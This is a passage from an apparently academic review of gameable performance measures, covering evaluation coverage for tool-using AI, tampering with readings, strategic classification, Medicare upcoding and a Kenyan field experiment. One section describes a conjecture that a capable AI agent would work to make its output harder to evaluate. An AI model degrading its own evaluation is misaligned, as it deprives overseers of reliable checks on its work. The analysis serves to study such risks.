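In the last row, an agent that nobody evaluates divides its effort perfectly, because it has absorbed the goal to some extent and always uses its whole effort budget. Evaluation can only worsen that division or leave it unchanged, so the model can't show the benefit of a score that makes an agent work harder.

Wang and Huang say the index can be computed before a system is deployed. The designer can find the weights by differentiating a reward model (a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs) and get the values by asking experts. But the index covers only the dimensions the designer lists, so it would omit checkability if nobody thought of it. Nadaf's (2026) software library for examining reward models, *reward-lens*, includes a module based on the index. The module uses a different formula, which rates how well a set of test probes covers each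 dimension, and it does not test Wang and Huang's predictions about effort.

### Do tools outrun evaluation?

Wang and Huang go on to argue that the problem grows as AI systems gain tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, namely whether the system uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, for instance whether the output of one makes a suitable input for the other. With T tools, of which a fraction α of the pairs interact, this gives at least

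N(T) = T + αT(T − 1)/2

dimensions, which grows with the square of T. If each evaluated dimension costs at least some fixed amount, and the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T², the covered share K/N tends to zero.

Suppose every pair of tools interacts and the budget covers three dimensions per tool. With five tools, the budget covers all 15 dimensions. With 20 tools there are 210 dimensions, and coverage falls to 29%. With 100 tools it falls to 6%.

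This argument depends on the assumption that the budget grows slowly. Wang and Huang defend it by arguing that adding a tool takes a roughly constant amount of work, while testing it against every existing tool takes more work each time. That is plausible if every pair of tools needs its own test, but not if one test, such as checking whether a finished program runs correctly, covers many pairs at once.

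Even if coverage does shrink to nothing, the harm doesn't necessarily keep growing. Wang and Huang say that it does and cite their earlier proof, but that proof doesn't establish how the loss changes with coverage. With the tool numbers above, every value and score weight equal to 1, and the table's other assumptions unchanged, the agent loses none of the best attainable value with five tools, 5.7% with 20 and 2.4% with 100. The loss shrinks again because a few evaluated dimensions can't draw much effort away from thousands of others that the agent also cares about.

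The result is quite different if the agent cares almost only about the score. With λ very close to 1, the agent with 100 tools would achieve about 24% of the best value. The loss can also keep growing if the principal puts ever larger weights on the few dimensions it evaluates. Wang and Huang propose giving the same model more tools and checking whether quality falls on the dimensions that aren't evaluated. The result would depend heavily on λ, so an experimenter would have to measure λ too.

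### Direction matters more than the number of dimensions

A deeper problem with the counting argument is that Wang and Huang's formula for the agent's weights is much more restrictive than their axiom. The axiom allows the evaluation to compress the N dimensions into K numbers in any way, but the formula assumes that the evaluation measures K of the dimensions separately and ignores the rest.

A single score can depend on every dimension. Suppose the score is the sum of v_i q_i, where q_i is the quality in dimension i. Then K is 1 however large N is, but the score weights each dimension by v_i, so u_i = v_i, every index is 1 and nothing is distorted. This is the one-channel case of the span condition. The balanced scorecards that Budde studied can also work with fewer measures than activities.

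If a score points only roughly toward the goal, the loss depends on the agent's costs as well as the angle between the score and the goal. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* generalises the congruence index to other cost functions for this reason. When activities compete, a score that points exactly along the goal remains undistorted, but the loss from a given misdirection can change.

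Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that one holistic evaluator could judge a whole piece of work. They reply that a single score gives the agent feedback in only one dimension, so the agent can improve in only one direction and all the perpendicular directions are uncontrolled. They are right that a single score leaves out information, since a school that learns only its total can't tell whether reading or arithmetic lowered it. But that doesn't show that a single score causes distortion. If the score points along the goal, a small change in a perpendicular direction leaves the goal's value unchanged, so those directions don't need to be controlled.

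The reply also conflicts with Wang and Huang's own examples. Reward models usually output a single number, and they find the weight of each dimension by differentiating that number. Such a model covers one dimension by the count in their reply, but at least two by the count in their sycophancy example.

Their reply does raise a real difficulty, which is building a score that is aligned with the goal. Holistic evaluation saves the work of measuring each dimension, but someone still has to learn how much each one is worth, including the interactions between tools, and the data for this may become hard to gather as the number of tools grows.

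Wang and Huang also concede that dimensions may be correlated. Careful reasoning, for example, can improve both accuracy and coherence, so effort on an evaluated dimension may also improve an unevaluated one. Underinvestment remains only if the unevaluated dimension needs some effort that the score doesn't reward. Wang and Huang go too far in saying that it remains whenever that dimension is imperfectly correlated with each evaluated one. Suppose a school teaches reading and arithmetic, and skill at word problems depends equally on both. Word problems are then imperfectly correlated with each subject, but a score that weights the two subjects equally still produces the best division of effort. Effort on an evaluated dimension can also harm an unevaluated one, as when drilling facts makes pupils less curious. Ignoring curiosity then does more harm than the formula suggests.

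### Agents that degrade the evaluation

So far the agent has taken the evaluation as given, which Wang and Huang call the Goodhart regime. They conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would also spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, which they call the Campbell regime. They suggest that below some threshold of capability, the agent gains more from effort on the work itself, but above it, returns from the work have diminished so far that the agent gains more by degrading the evaluation. Adding coverage could then fail to help, because the agent might degrade the evaluation faster than the principal could extend it. They also conjecture a "capability trap", a range above the threshold in which a more capable agent leaves the principal worse off.

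They say explicitly that they have not proved either conjecture. Both conjectures rest on the assumption that evaluation covers less as agents become more capable, if only because longer and more complicated work is harder to judge. They also have not shown in general that the benefit of degrading the evaluation rises steadily enough to produce a single threshold.

In their formula, an agent that makes a dimension impossible to evaluate loses the reward λw_i for that dimension and gains nothing in return, so it would have no reason to degrade the evaluation, however capable it was. The conjecture therefore also needs another assumption, for instance that an evaluator who can't judge part of the work treats that part as done well. Evaluators may well do this, since an inspector who can't follow a school's records may be reluctant to fail the school. A principal who gives no credit for what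 it can't check would remove the motive to degrade the evaluation, but would also penalise honest work that is hard to judge.

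## What a gameable measure costs, and when to drop it

Often the only measure of a neglected part of the goal is one the agent can falsify. An authority that wants schools to build persistence might have no measure of it except teachers' reports on their own pupils. It could ignore the reports, give them full weight or choose a weight in between.

### Tampering with a reading

To add gaming to the linear model, suppose the agent can tamper with channel j by an amount t_j. The reading becomes

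m_j·a + τ_j t_j + ε_j

where τ_j is how far one unit of tampering moves the reading. Tampering costs the agent ½t_j² and adds nothing to g·a. A channel with τ_j = 0 is clean, and a higher τ_j makes the channel cheaper to game.

One more unit of tampering raises the expected score by w_jτ_j and costs the agent t_j at the margin. The agent therefore chooses t_j = w_jτ_j, which inflates the reading by τ_j²w_j and costs ½τ_j²w_j².

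Consider a school with g = (1, 1), a clean test with m_1 = (1, 0), and a teachers' report on persistence with m_2 = (0, 1) and τ_2 = 2. (These numbers are an illustration and do not come from a published study.) Leave noise aside. The test has its best weight at 1 and yields a surplus of ½. Giving the report a weight of w adds

w − ½w² − 2w² = w − 2.5w²

where the terms on the left are the value of the extra persistence work, the cost of that work and the cost of the tampering.

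| Weight on the report | Persistence work | Tampering | Surplus added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1.5 |

At the best weight, 0.2, the average reading is 1, of which 0.2 is real work and 0.8 is tampering. So a measure can be worth scoring even when four-fifths of what it records is false. The authority can allow for the inflation by lowering the fixed part of the payment.

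Tampering makes up four-fifths of the reading at every positive weight, so a heavier weight doesn't make the report less truthful. But the waste grows with w², as does the cost of risk, so a small weight helps and a large one does harm. Putting full weight on the report would lower the total surplus from 0.5 to −1.

If the report is also noisy and the agent dislikes risk, the best weight is

w_2 = 1 / (1 + τ_2² + rσ_2²)

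and the report adds half that weight to the surplus. Tampering and noise therefore reduce the weight in the same way. The report with τ_2 = 2 is worth exactly as much as the untampered but noisy persistence channel with variance 4, which also earned a weight of 0.2.

The best weight never reaches zero in this model, but it can become too small to matter. With τ_2 = 10, the best weight is about 0.01 and the report adds about 0.005. An authority should then drop the report if collecting it costs more than that, or if the only options are full weight and none. These results assume that tampering wastes the agent's resources but does not damage the goal directly.

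### Predicting from features that people can change

A principal that only wants to predict something faces a different version of the problem. Lenders predict who will repay, and governments predict which households are poor, using information that those people can change. Computer scientists study this as strategic classification, in which a decision maker chooses a prediction rule and agents respond by altering their features (the channels that enter the prediction). Moritz Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but they also gave an efficient method for some kinds of manipulation cost. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) places linear rules with quadratic costs in the class that Hardt and colleagues explored.

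Medicare Advantage is a large example. The US government pays private insurers to cover patients, and pays more for those with more diagnoses or more severe ones. Insurers can get paid more by recording extra or more severe diagnoses, which is called upcoding. They pay contractors to search patients' charts for diagnoses to add. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission that upcoding would cost the government $40 billion in 2025.

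Kaur and colleagues model a decision maker who publishes the prediction

θ·x + b

where x lists a patient's features, θ lists their coefficients (the weights) and b is a constant called the intercept. The insurer gains one unit for each unit that the prediction rises, and its cost of altering the features is quadratic. In the simple case where altering one feature doesn't affect the cost of altering another, the insurer raises feature j by k_jθ_j. Here k_j is how easy the feature is to game, and it plays the part of τ_j² in the school example.

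The insurer's response doesn't depend on the patient. Every prediction therefore rises by the same amount, Σ_j k_jθ_j². Let θ* be the coefficients that predict best on honest data, and let σ² be the average squared error that remains even then. After manipulation, the average squared error is

σ² + D(θ) + (b + Σ_j k_jθ_j²)²

where D(θ) is the average squared difference between the predictions of θ and those of θ* on honest data. The last term is the error from gaming.

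If the decision maker knows every k_j, it can remove that error completely by keeping the coefficients θ* and setting b = −Σ_j k_jθ*_j². For example, if there is one feature, with θ* = 1 and k = 1.5, insurers inflate every prediction by 1.5, the decision maker subtracts 1.5, and the predictions are as accurate as they were without gaming. Subtracting a constant corrects every prediction because all the insurers in the model are equally good at gaming.

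Gaming still does harm when predictions are accurate. In the one-feature example, the insurer spends 0.75 per patient on altering records, and the error formula leaves that spending out. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, point out that a firm might accept a test that everyone wastes effort on gaming, but a planner who cares about welfare might not. To account for this, they add the agents' manipulation costs to what the decision maker minimises.

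### Why dropping a feature can help

Kaur and colleagues argue that officials rarely design a formula from scratch and usually change only a few coarse settings in an existing system. For 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, removed protein-calorie malnutrition and angina pectoris from the payment formula because insurers' coding practices affected them. It also gave related diagnoses, such as diabetes with and without complications, the same coefficient, so that an insurer gains nothing by recording the more serious form.

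Kaur and colleagues study two such settings. One is choosing which features to keep. The other is ridge regression, which fits the coefficients to honest data while adding a penalty of λ times the sum of their squares. A larger λ shrinks the coefficients, which weakens the incentive to game. But the same λ applies to every feature, so the decision maker can't shrink the coefficients on gameable features without also shrinking the others. The intercept stays at its value for honest data, which is zero once the data are centred.

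If the decision maker could choose every coefficient freely, dropping a feature would never reduce the error, however gameable the feature is, because they could set its coefficient to zero instead.

A small example shows how a single ridge setting changes this. Suppose two uncorrelated features each have variance 1 and matter equally, with θ* = (1, 1). The table gives the error above σ² at the best settings.

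| Ease of gaming | Each coefficient tuned | Both kept, one ridge setting | One feature dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 0.62 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 4 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.62 |

In the first row, the ideal rule keeps the clean feature's coefficient at 1 and cuts the gameable one's to 0.28. Ridge has to shrink both equally, and the best it can do is 0.34 for each. This shrinks the clean feature's coefficient so much that the decision maker does better to drop the gameable feature. In the second row, both features are equally easy to game, so the ideal rule also shrinks them equally. Ridge therefore loses nothing, and both features should stay. The easily gamed feature is worth dropping in the first row because it is paired with a clean one, not because it is easier to game there than in the second row.

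Kaur and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. Their benchmark is the lowest error that any choice of coefficients can achieve with a zero intercept. For a set S of retained features and the best λ, they prove that the error exceeds the benchmark by at most

predictive loss − manipulability gain + heterogeneity gap

Dropping a feature loses the predictive information that the retained features can't replace. This loss is small if a retained feature is closely correlated with the dropped one.

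The manipulability gain is the reduction in what Kaur and colleagues call the strategic burden. For any set of features, the burden is the smallest possible value of

D_S(θ) + (Σ_j k_jθ_j²)²

where D_S(θ) is the accuracy lost by moving the coefficients away from the best honest fit on S. A set has a heavy burden if the decision maker must either tolerate a lot of gaming or distort the coefficients to discourage it.

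The heterogeneity gap is an upper bound on the loss from using a single λ. It equals C_H(S)·δ_H(S)², where δ_H(S) measures how far the retained features are from being equally easy to game. For uncorrelated features with variance 1, δ_H is half the difference between the largest and smallest k_j. The factor C_H depends on the size of the coefficients and on how gameable the features are overall.

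In the first row of the table, dropping the gameable feature causes a predictive loss of 1 and a manipulability gain of 0.62, for a net loss of 0.38. Keeping it causes a loss of 0.47 because of the single λ, so dropping it is slightly better.

With freely chosen coefficients, a smaller set of measures is never better, so the manipulability gain from dropping a measure never exceeds the predictive loss. The common argument that a measure should be dropped because it is easy to game is therefore not enough by itself. Dropping a measure helps only if it reduces the loss from the single λ by more than the predictive loss minus the manipulability gain.

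The theorem is more useful for identifying what matters than for predicting how much it matters. In the first row of the table, its formula allows a heterogeneity gap of about 395,000 when both features stay, while the actual loss is 0.47. An agency would have to calculate the errors directly, as Kaur and colleagues do in their examples.

One of these examples has four features, including one that predicts well but is easy to game and a less gameable proxy for it that has no predictive value of its own. When the two are closely enough correlated and the first is gameable enough, the best set leaves out the first and includes the proxy. In another example, two easily gamed features usually stay in the best set as long as they are about equally easy to game, and the decision maker increases λ instead of dropping them. Kaur and colleagues therefore suggest that audits can help by making features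 more similar in how easy they are to game, even if the law prevents the agency from removing a feature.

Checking a feature also takes work, which the model leaves out. Björkegren and colleagues (2020) cite a study of anti-poverty programs by Paul Niehaus and colleagues. It found that if the officials who apply the rules are corruptible, adding poverty indicators can worsen the targeting of benefits, because eligibility becomes harder to verify. Giving an indicator a low weight may not solve this, since someone still has to check it.

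### When the cost of gaming is uncertain

Correcting the intercept is the ideal remedy if the decision maker knows how easy each feature is to game. In practice, the decision maker has to estimate this, and Kaur and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong.

Feature 1 predicts the outcome directly, so θ* = (1, 0). Feature 2 is a proxy whose correlation with it is 0.98. The decision maker knows that k_2 = ½, but only that k_1 lies between ½ and 2½. If it uses feature 1 alone and assumes the middle value of 1½, it subtracts 1½ from every prediction. If k_1 is actually 2½, every prediction is still 1 too high.

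| Rule | Worst error above σ² |
|---|---|
| Feature 1 only, with intercept correction | 1 |
| Proxy only, no shrinkage | 0.270 |
| Both features, ridge with λ = 1 | 0.240 |
| Proxy only, ridge with λ = ¼ | 0.172 |

Dropping feature 1 removes the uncertainty about k_1 with a predictive loss of only 0.04, because the proxy carries nearly the same information. Most of the remaining error in the second row comes from gaming of the proxy, and shrinking the proxy's coefficient from 0.98 to 0.78 reduces that error. Kaur and colleagues conclude that feature selection and ridge can make a rule more robust than an intercept correction does.

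But the comparison leaves out rules that combine these remedies. Since the decision maker knows k_2, it can use the proxy without shrinkage and subtract the 0.48 by which gaming inflates the prediction. The worst error then falls to 0.04, less than a quarter of the best figure in the table. The example therefore gives good reason to avoid features whose gameability is uncertain, but little reason to leave the intercept unchanged.

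Dropping feature 1 completely isn't ideal here either. If the intercept has to stay at zero but the decision maker can choose both coefficients, the best choice is about 0.15 on feature 1 and 0.65 on the proxy, which gives a worst error of 0.134.

Using even a rough estimate of how hard behaviours are to game can be much better than ignoring gaming. Björkegren and colleagues' 2020 paper includes a simulation with three behaviours, one of them very predictive and very easy to game. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 3,961 once people responded to it, while a rule that anticipated the response had an error of 1.9. That rule's error rose to 10.8 when the designer thought gaming was twice as hard as it was and ignored interactions between the behaviours.

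### Upcoding in Medicare Advantage

Kaur and colleagues applied their method to a simulated version of Medicare's payment formula, which has 115 diagnosis groups. They started from a proposal by Richard Kronick and colleagues to remove the ten sets of diagnoses that contributed most to intensive coding by Medicare Advantage insurers.

Kaur and colleagues needed data on patients' health that upcoding had not affected, so they simulated 5,000 beneficiaries. They used software that generates realistic combinations of diagnoses from a national survey in which people reported their own conditions. Only 30 of the 115 diagnosis groups appeared in the simulated data, partly because the survey's privacy rules prevent the export of rare combinations. They took the government's published coefficients as the true θ* and generated each patient's outcome from them. They then set the ease of gaming for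 each diagnosis to match the shifts in coding that Kronick and colleagues had reported.

With 30 diagnosis groups, there are over a billion possible sets to compare. The researchers therefore gave each group a provisional weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights to reduce the error after manipulation. They kept the groups with the largest weights, then added, dropped or swapped groups one at a time as long as this reduced the error. They repeated this for different values of λ.

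The lowest error came from keeping 20 groups, but keeping 25 was nearly as good. With 25, the error after manipulation was about 40% lower than with ridge on all 30. It was also lower than with any of the simpler approaches that Kaur and colleagues tried:

- excluding the diagnoses on Kronick's list and using ridge on the rest
- choosing diagnoses only by how well they predict
- choosing them only by how hard they are to game
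- choosing a good set but not shrinking its coefficients

Only six of the ten sets of diagnoses on Kronick's list occurred in the data. The 25-group design kept all six and dropped other groups, while the 20-group design kept some of the six. This is a counterexample to the idea that an agency should remove whatever insurers upcode most. Kaur and colleagues also found no simple pattern in how predictive or gameable the dropped diagnoses were.

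The results are much weaker evidence about what Medicare should do. The insurers were simulated and responded exactly as the model assumes. The model also lets an insurer raise a diagnosis by any amount, although a real diagnosis is either on a patient's record or not. Because 85 diagnosis groups are missing, the best set for the real formula could be quite different. Kaur and colleagues mention that they treat manipulation costs as known, quadratic and the same for every insurer, and that they study only a single round of play.

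The 40% figure also depends on the intercept staying at zero. Because every simulated insurer inflates its predictions by the same known amount, subtracting that amount would have removed all the error from gaming, even with all 30 groups and no shrinkage. The study therefore shows how to use the two coarse settings well, but it doesn't show that they are the best response to upcoding.

### A field experiment in Kenya

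Working with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners to test a rule that anticipates gaming. Their app recorded over 1,000 measures of how people used their phones, much like the apps that lenders in Kenya use to decide who gets a loan. Borrowers do game such apps. In a case Bloomberg reported in 2015, a man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

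The researchers object to simply excluding manipulable behaviours, because this treats every included behaviour as impossible to manipulate and every excluded one as costless to manipulate. People can change most behaviours at some cost, so the researchers estimated those costs and chose the coefficients that would predict best after people had changed their behaviour in response.

To measure how hard each behaviour was to manipulate, the researchers gave each participant a randomly chosen task each week. In control weeks, people received a fixed payment however they used their phones, which showed their normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid them for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers varied the behaviour and the rate, and some rates were negative. A behaviour that changes a lot for a small reward must be easy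 to manipulate.

In the model, x extra actions a week cost a participant ½cx², so a reward of β per action produces β/c extra actions. The estimate of c was about 0.035 cents for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. A reward of one cent per action would lead to about 29 more texts, 2 more outgoing calls or 1 more incoming call a week. Complicated measures, such as the average length of a call, were much harder to change. Some of the underlying estimates were imprecise. For example, the direct estimate was 24.5 extra texts for each cent of reward, with a standard error of 16.1.

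In the last part of the experiment, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some participants faced a rule from LASSO, a standard method that shrinks coefficients and drops weak predictors. Others faced the strategy-robust rule, which accounted for the estimated costs. The researchers also varied whether participants saw the rule, and they limited each rule to three behaviours so that people could understand it.

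| Behaviour | LASSO coefficient | Strategy-robust coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Outgoing texts | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming texts | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0 | −0.121 |

The LASSO and strategy-robust rules both predict income, with coefficients in cents per action. Relative to LASSO, the strategy-robust rule cut the coefficient on calls by 13% and the coefficient on outgoing texts by 73%. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate. So it dropped one behaviour, but most of the adjustment came from shrinking the coefficients by different amounts, which ridge can't do.

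LASSO can also drop the wrong feature. In one of the researchers' simulations, the more predictive of two features was also much easier to manipulate. As the LASSO penalty grew, the harder-to-manipulate feature disappeared from the rule first, because LASSO assumes that behaviour won't change.

When participants could see the rules, the strategy-robust ones predicted better than those from LASSO. Across all the characteristics the app tried to guess, their typical error (the root mean square) was $4.13, 11% lower than LASSO's $4.64. The standard errors were $0.13 and $0.17, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For income alone, the errors were $3.48 and $3.68, a difference well within sampling error.

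Björkegren and colleagues also estimated how much disclosing a rule increases its error. LASSO's error was $3.78 when participants didn't know the rule, and disclosure raised it by 23%. The strategy-robust rules, when disclosed, had an error only 9.3% above that $3.78 baseline. When nobody saw the rules, the strategy-robust rules had an error of $3.71, so anticipating gaming did not noticeably reduce accuracy even where people had little idea how to game.

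The experiment supports the direction of the theory's prediction more than its size. The researchers' model had predicted errors of $7.78 for disclosed LASSO rules and $4.02 for disclosed strategy-robust ones, an advantage of $3.76 for the latter. The actual advantage was $0.51, because the model was nearly right about the strategy-robust rules but greatly overestimated LASSO's error. Phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. Better predictors could have led to larger coefficients and stronger reasons to game.

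An organisation could instead wait for people to game its rule and then re-estimate the coefficients. Björkegren and colleagues found in a simulation with three behaviours that repeating this process can fail to converge. The ordinary rule had an average squared error of about 4,200 after people responded. Retraining on the new data reduced the error to about 1,490, but the next round restored almost the original coefficients and an error of about 4,200. The strategy-robust rule had an error of 6.9.

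Measuring manipulation costs by experiment takes time and money, so Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also tried asking people how they would respond to hypothetical rewards. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, they report that a call was about 1.4 times as costly to manipulate as a text based on the survey, but about 14 times as costly based on the experiment. Their model still predicted that a rule based on the survey would achieve about four-fifths of the available improvement in predicting income when the rule is disclosed, but no improvement in predicting intelligence.

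## How gaming destroys information, and what commitment changes

Subtracting a constant from Medicare's predictions corrects the error from upcoding only if every insurer is equally good at upcoding, as in Kaur and colleagues' model. Real agents differ in how well they can game a measure. An examiner, for example, can't tell which applicants had a tutor who knows the exam, so the scores reflect both quality and skill at gaming.

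### Equal and unequal gaming

Suppose an authority judges the quality of four schools by one reading. If nothing depended on the reading, the two good schools, A and B, would each score 1, and the two poor ones, C and D, would each score 0. Once the authority announces that it will give the reading full weight, every school that knows how to game it raises its reading by 1.

| School | True quality | Reading if all four game | Reading if only A and C game |
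|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If all four schools game the measure, the authority subtracts 1 from every reading and recovers each school's quality exactly. If only A and C game it, B and C have the same reading although B is good and C is poor, and subtracting a constant from every reading cannot separate them. If the authority subtracts the average inflation of ½, its estimates are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, each wrong by ½. Ignoring the readings and estimating every school's quality as ½ would be just as accurate.

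### Why a smaller weight gives better data

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study what a principal should do about this. In their model, each agent has a natural action η, which is the reading it would produce if nothing depended on it, and a gaming ability γ. The principal sees only the actual reading x and estimates η with the linear rule

y = wx + c

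where w is the weight and c is a constant. The agent wants a high estimate but pays to move its reading, so its payoff is

y − (x − η)² / (2mγ)

where m describes how easy the reading is for everyone to manipulate. As in the tampering model, the agent raises its reading until the marginal cost equals the marginal gain, so it chooses

x = η + mwγ

In the school example, m is 1, and γ is 1 for A and C and 0 for B and D. A larger weight leads those who are good at gaming to inflate their readings more, which makes the readings a worse guide to quality.

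Suppose the authority finds out each year how good the schools really were and re-estimates the weight. The best weight for the readings 2, 1, 1 and 0 is only ½. The schools respond by gaming half as much, and the best weight for the new readings is 0.8. The next estimates are 0.61 and 0.73, and the process settles at about 0.68. Frankel and Kartik call such a weight a fixed point, because it is the best weight for the data it produces. It is also the equilibrium when the authority can't commit to a weight and makes full use of whatever it sees.

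The principal can do better by committing to a smaller weight. If natural actions and gaming ability are uncorrelated and c makes the estimates right on average, the average squared error is

(1 − w)²σ_η² + m²w⁴σ_γ²

where σ_η² and σ_γ² are the variances of η and γ. The gaming term rises with the fourth power of w because a larger weight both causes more gaming and passes more of it on to the estimate.

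Frankel and Kartik split the total error into two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain if the principal used the data in the best linear way. Misallocation is the extra error from using the data in any other way. The table gives both for the four schools, as percentages of the error from ignoring the readings.

| Weight | Information loss | Misallocation | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
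| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.59 (best with commitment) | 25.8% | 3.1% | 28.9% |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 31.8% | 0% | 31.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The proof starts at the fixed point, where misallocation is zero, its minimum. If the principal cuts the weight slightly, misallocation rises in proportion to the square of the cut, while information loss falls in proportion to the cut itself. A small enough cut therefore reduces the total error. Frankel and Kartik then show that the best weight is positive and below every positive fixed point. This is harder to prove because there can be several fixed points and the error may not have a simple shape.

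The best weight, 0.59, is hard to keep to because once the authority has announced it and the schools have responded, the data justify a weight of 0.74. An authority that switches to 0.74 gets better estimates that year, but schools that expect the switch will game more from the start.

Commitment reduces the error by only about 9% in this example. When η and γ are uncorrelated, the best weight is never more than about 21% below the fixed point. The gain can be much larger if the worst agents are the ablest gamers, as when sellers of poor products buy the most fake reviews. In the extreme case, gaming ability is perfectly negatively correlated with quality. If mσ_γ/σ_η is ¼ in that case, gaming halves the differences between the readings at a weight of 2, so doubling the readings restores them perfectly, but it eliminates the differences at a weight of 4. Frankel and Kartik show that close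 to this case, an uncommitted principal's estimates can be barely better than a guess, while a committed principal's are almost always right.

The case for committing to a smaller weight than the fixed point depends on what the principal wants. A college might value an applicant's skill at preparing for exams, since that skill may help in later courses. With uncorrelated traits and m = 1, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the principal wants to estimate, the principal should commit to a larger weight than the fixed point. The conclusion can also reverse if the effort that raises the reading is useful in itself. If the principal cares about the agents' wasted effort, it has another reason to choose a small weight.

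### Scoring several channels

Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, extends this to many channels. Each agent has a natural level and a gaming ability δ_j on every channel, and it inflates channel j by w_jδ_j. Its total estimate therefore rises by

Σ_j w_j²δ_j

Ball proves that gaming destroys no information if and only if this sum, computed with the weights that would be best if no one gamed the data, is the same for every agent. Agents can therefore differ in how well they game each channel, as long as those differences cancel out in the sum.

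When the sums differ, the result depends on how much commitment is available. Consider a lender estimating a borrower's creditworthiness. It might see all the borrower's features, with no commitment. It might see only a score from a firm that has committed to a formula, and be free to respond as it likes. Or it might commit to its own lending rule.

Ball's main example has two features, each equal to creditworthiness plus an independent error. Creditworthiness and both errors have variance 1. Gaming ability has a standard deviation of 1 on the first feature and, here, 2 on the second. Solving Ball's equations for this case gives the following weights.

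| Arrangement | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaming | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.3333 |
| Lender sees both features | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.3770 |
| Lender sees only the best score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.3765 |
| Lender commits to a rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.3747 |

If the lender could see the two features separately, it would want weights of 0.335 and 0.289. The scoring firm deliberately underweights the second feature, because gaming ability varies more there and does more damage. If the firm underweighted both, the lender would notice that a one-point difference in the score meant more than a one-point difference in creditworthiness, and would scale the score back up. The firm therefore overweights the first feature to keep the score right on average. The lender knows all this but can't rebalance the features, because it sees only the combined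 score.

Ball shows that this pattern holds for any number of features with independent errors, except in special cases where the best score is the same as the uncommitted lender's own rule. The features to underweight most are those with a low value of

σ_ε³ / σ_δ

where σ_ε is the standard deviation of the feature's error and σ_δ is that of gaming ability. A more accurate feature is therefore more underweighted. It still gets a larger weight than a less accurate feature that is otherwise the same, but the weight falls further short of what the lender would want after seeing the data.

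With only one feature, a linear score doesn't help, because the lender can work out the reading from the score. In the two-feature example, the score achieves about a quarter of the improvement that full commitment would bring. Even full commitment removes only about a twentieth of the error that gaming adds.

### When an extra channel does harm

The argument that a free measure can't hurt assumes that the principal can keep the measure's weight at zero. A principal that uses whatever it sees can't do that.

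Another of Ball's numerical examples shows the consequence. Creditworthiness has a variance of 9. Two features each have a natural variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with each other. Their covariances with creditworthiness are 4 and 1, and gaming ability has a variance of 1 on each feature and is independent between them. (Ball uses these numbers to show that an uncommitted lender can do slightly better when gaming ability on the second feature becomes more variable. The comparison below follows from his equations but isn't in his paper.)

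| What the lender has | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Both features, no commitment | 4.317 |
| First feature only, no commitment | 4.282 |
| Only the best score built from both | 4.268 |
| Commitment to a rule | 4.000 |

The second feature makes an uncommitted lender worse off. Its main use is to correct errors in the first feature, so the lender gives it a small negative weight. If borrowers didn't react, this would reduce the error from 4.282 to 4.263. But the correction also makes the first feature more trustworthy, so the lender raises the weight on it from 1.180 to 1.195. Borrowers then game the first feature more, which adds more error than the correction removes.

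A committed lender gives the two features weights of exactly 1 and 0, so the second feature neither helps nor harms it. Without commitment those weights wouldn't last, because once borrowers had responded to them, the lender would want to change them to 1.4 and −0.2. The harm from having the second feature is under 1% of the error here, so the example shows that an extra feature can hurt but doesn't suggest that it usually hurts much.

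Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, find that commitment matters in the same way for prediction rules of any kind. They compare a model class, the set of rules a learner can choose from, with a larger class that contains it. If the learner commits first, the larger class can never hurt, for the same reason that a free measure can't. If the agents move first, adding a feature, which enlarges the class, can hurt. The larger class fits at least as well for any given manipulation of the data, but the agents may choose a more damaging manipulation if they know the learner will use the larger class.

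The larger class can also hurt when neither side commits. In one of Handina and Mazumdar's examples, protesters want a learner not to use certain features, and they fill their own data with random noise if it does. Suppose a yes-or-no prediction is wrong 5% of the time with all the features and 10% of the time without the disputed ones. If the protesters supply more than about 11% of the data, the learner does better without the disputed features. But a learner that can use them will, because they improve its predictions whatever the protesters do.

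Handina and Mazumdar also prove a general result for games with a single equilibrium and smooth, convex losses. If some other pair of actions would make the learner better off without making the agents worse off, the learner can gain by restricting its model class. The reasoning resembles Frankel and Kartik's. At the equilibrium, a small change in the learner's rule has almost no direct effect on its loss, but it changes what the agents do, and in one direction that change helps the learner.

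The theorem is less surprising than it may sound, because the restricted class can contain just one rule, and restricting oneself to a single rule is the same as committing to it. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find a good restriction, and the construction in its proof uses information about the agents' losses that the learner may not have. The result doesn't apply to zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Commitment brings no advantage in those games, and a larger class doesn't hurt.

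### When better monitoring reveals less

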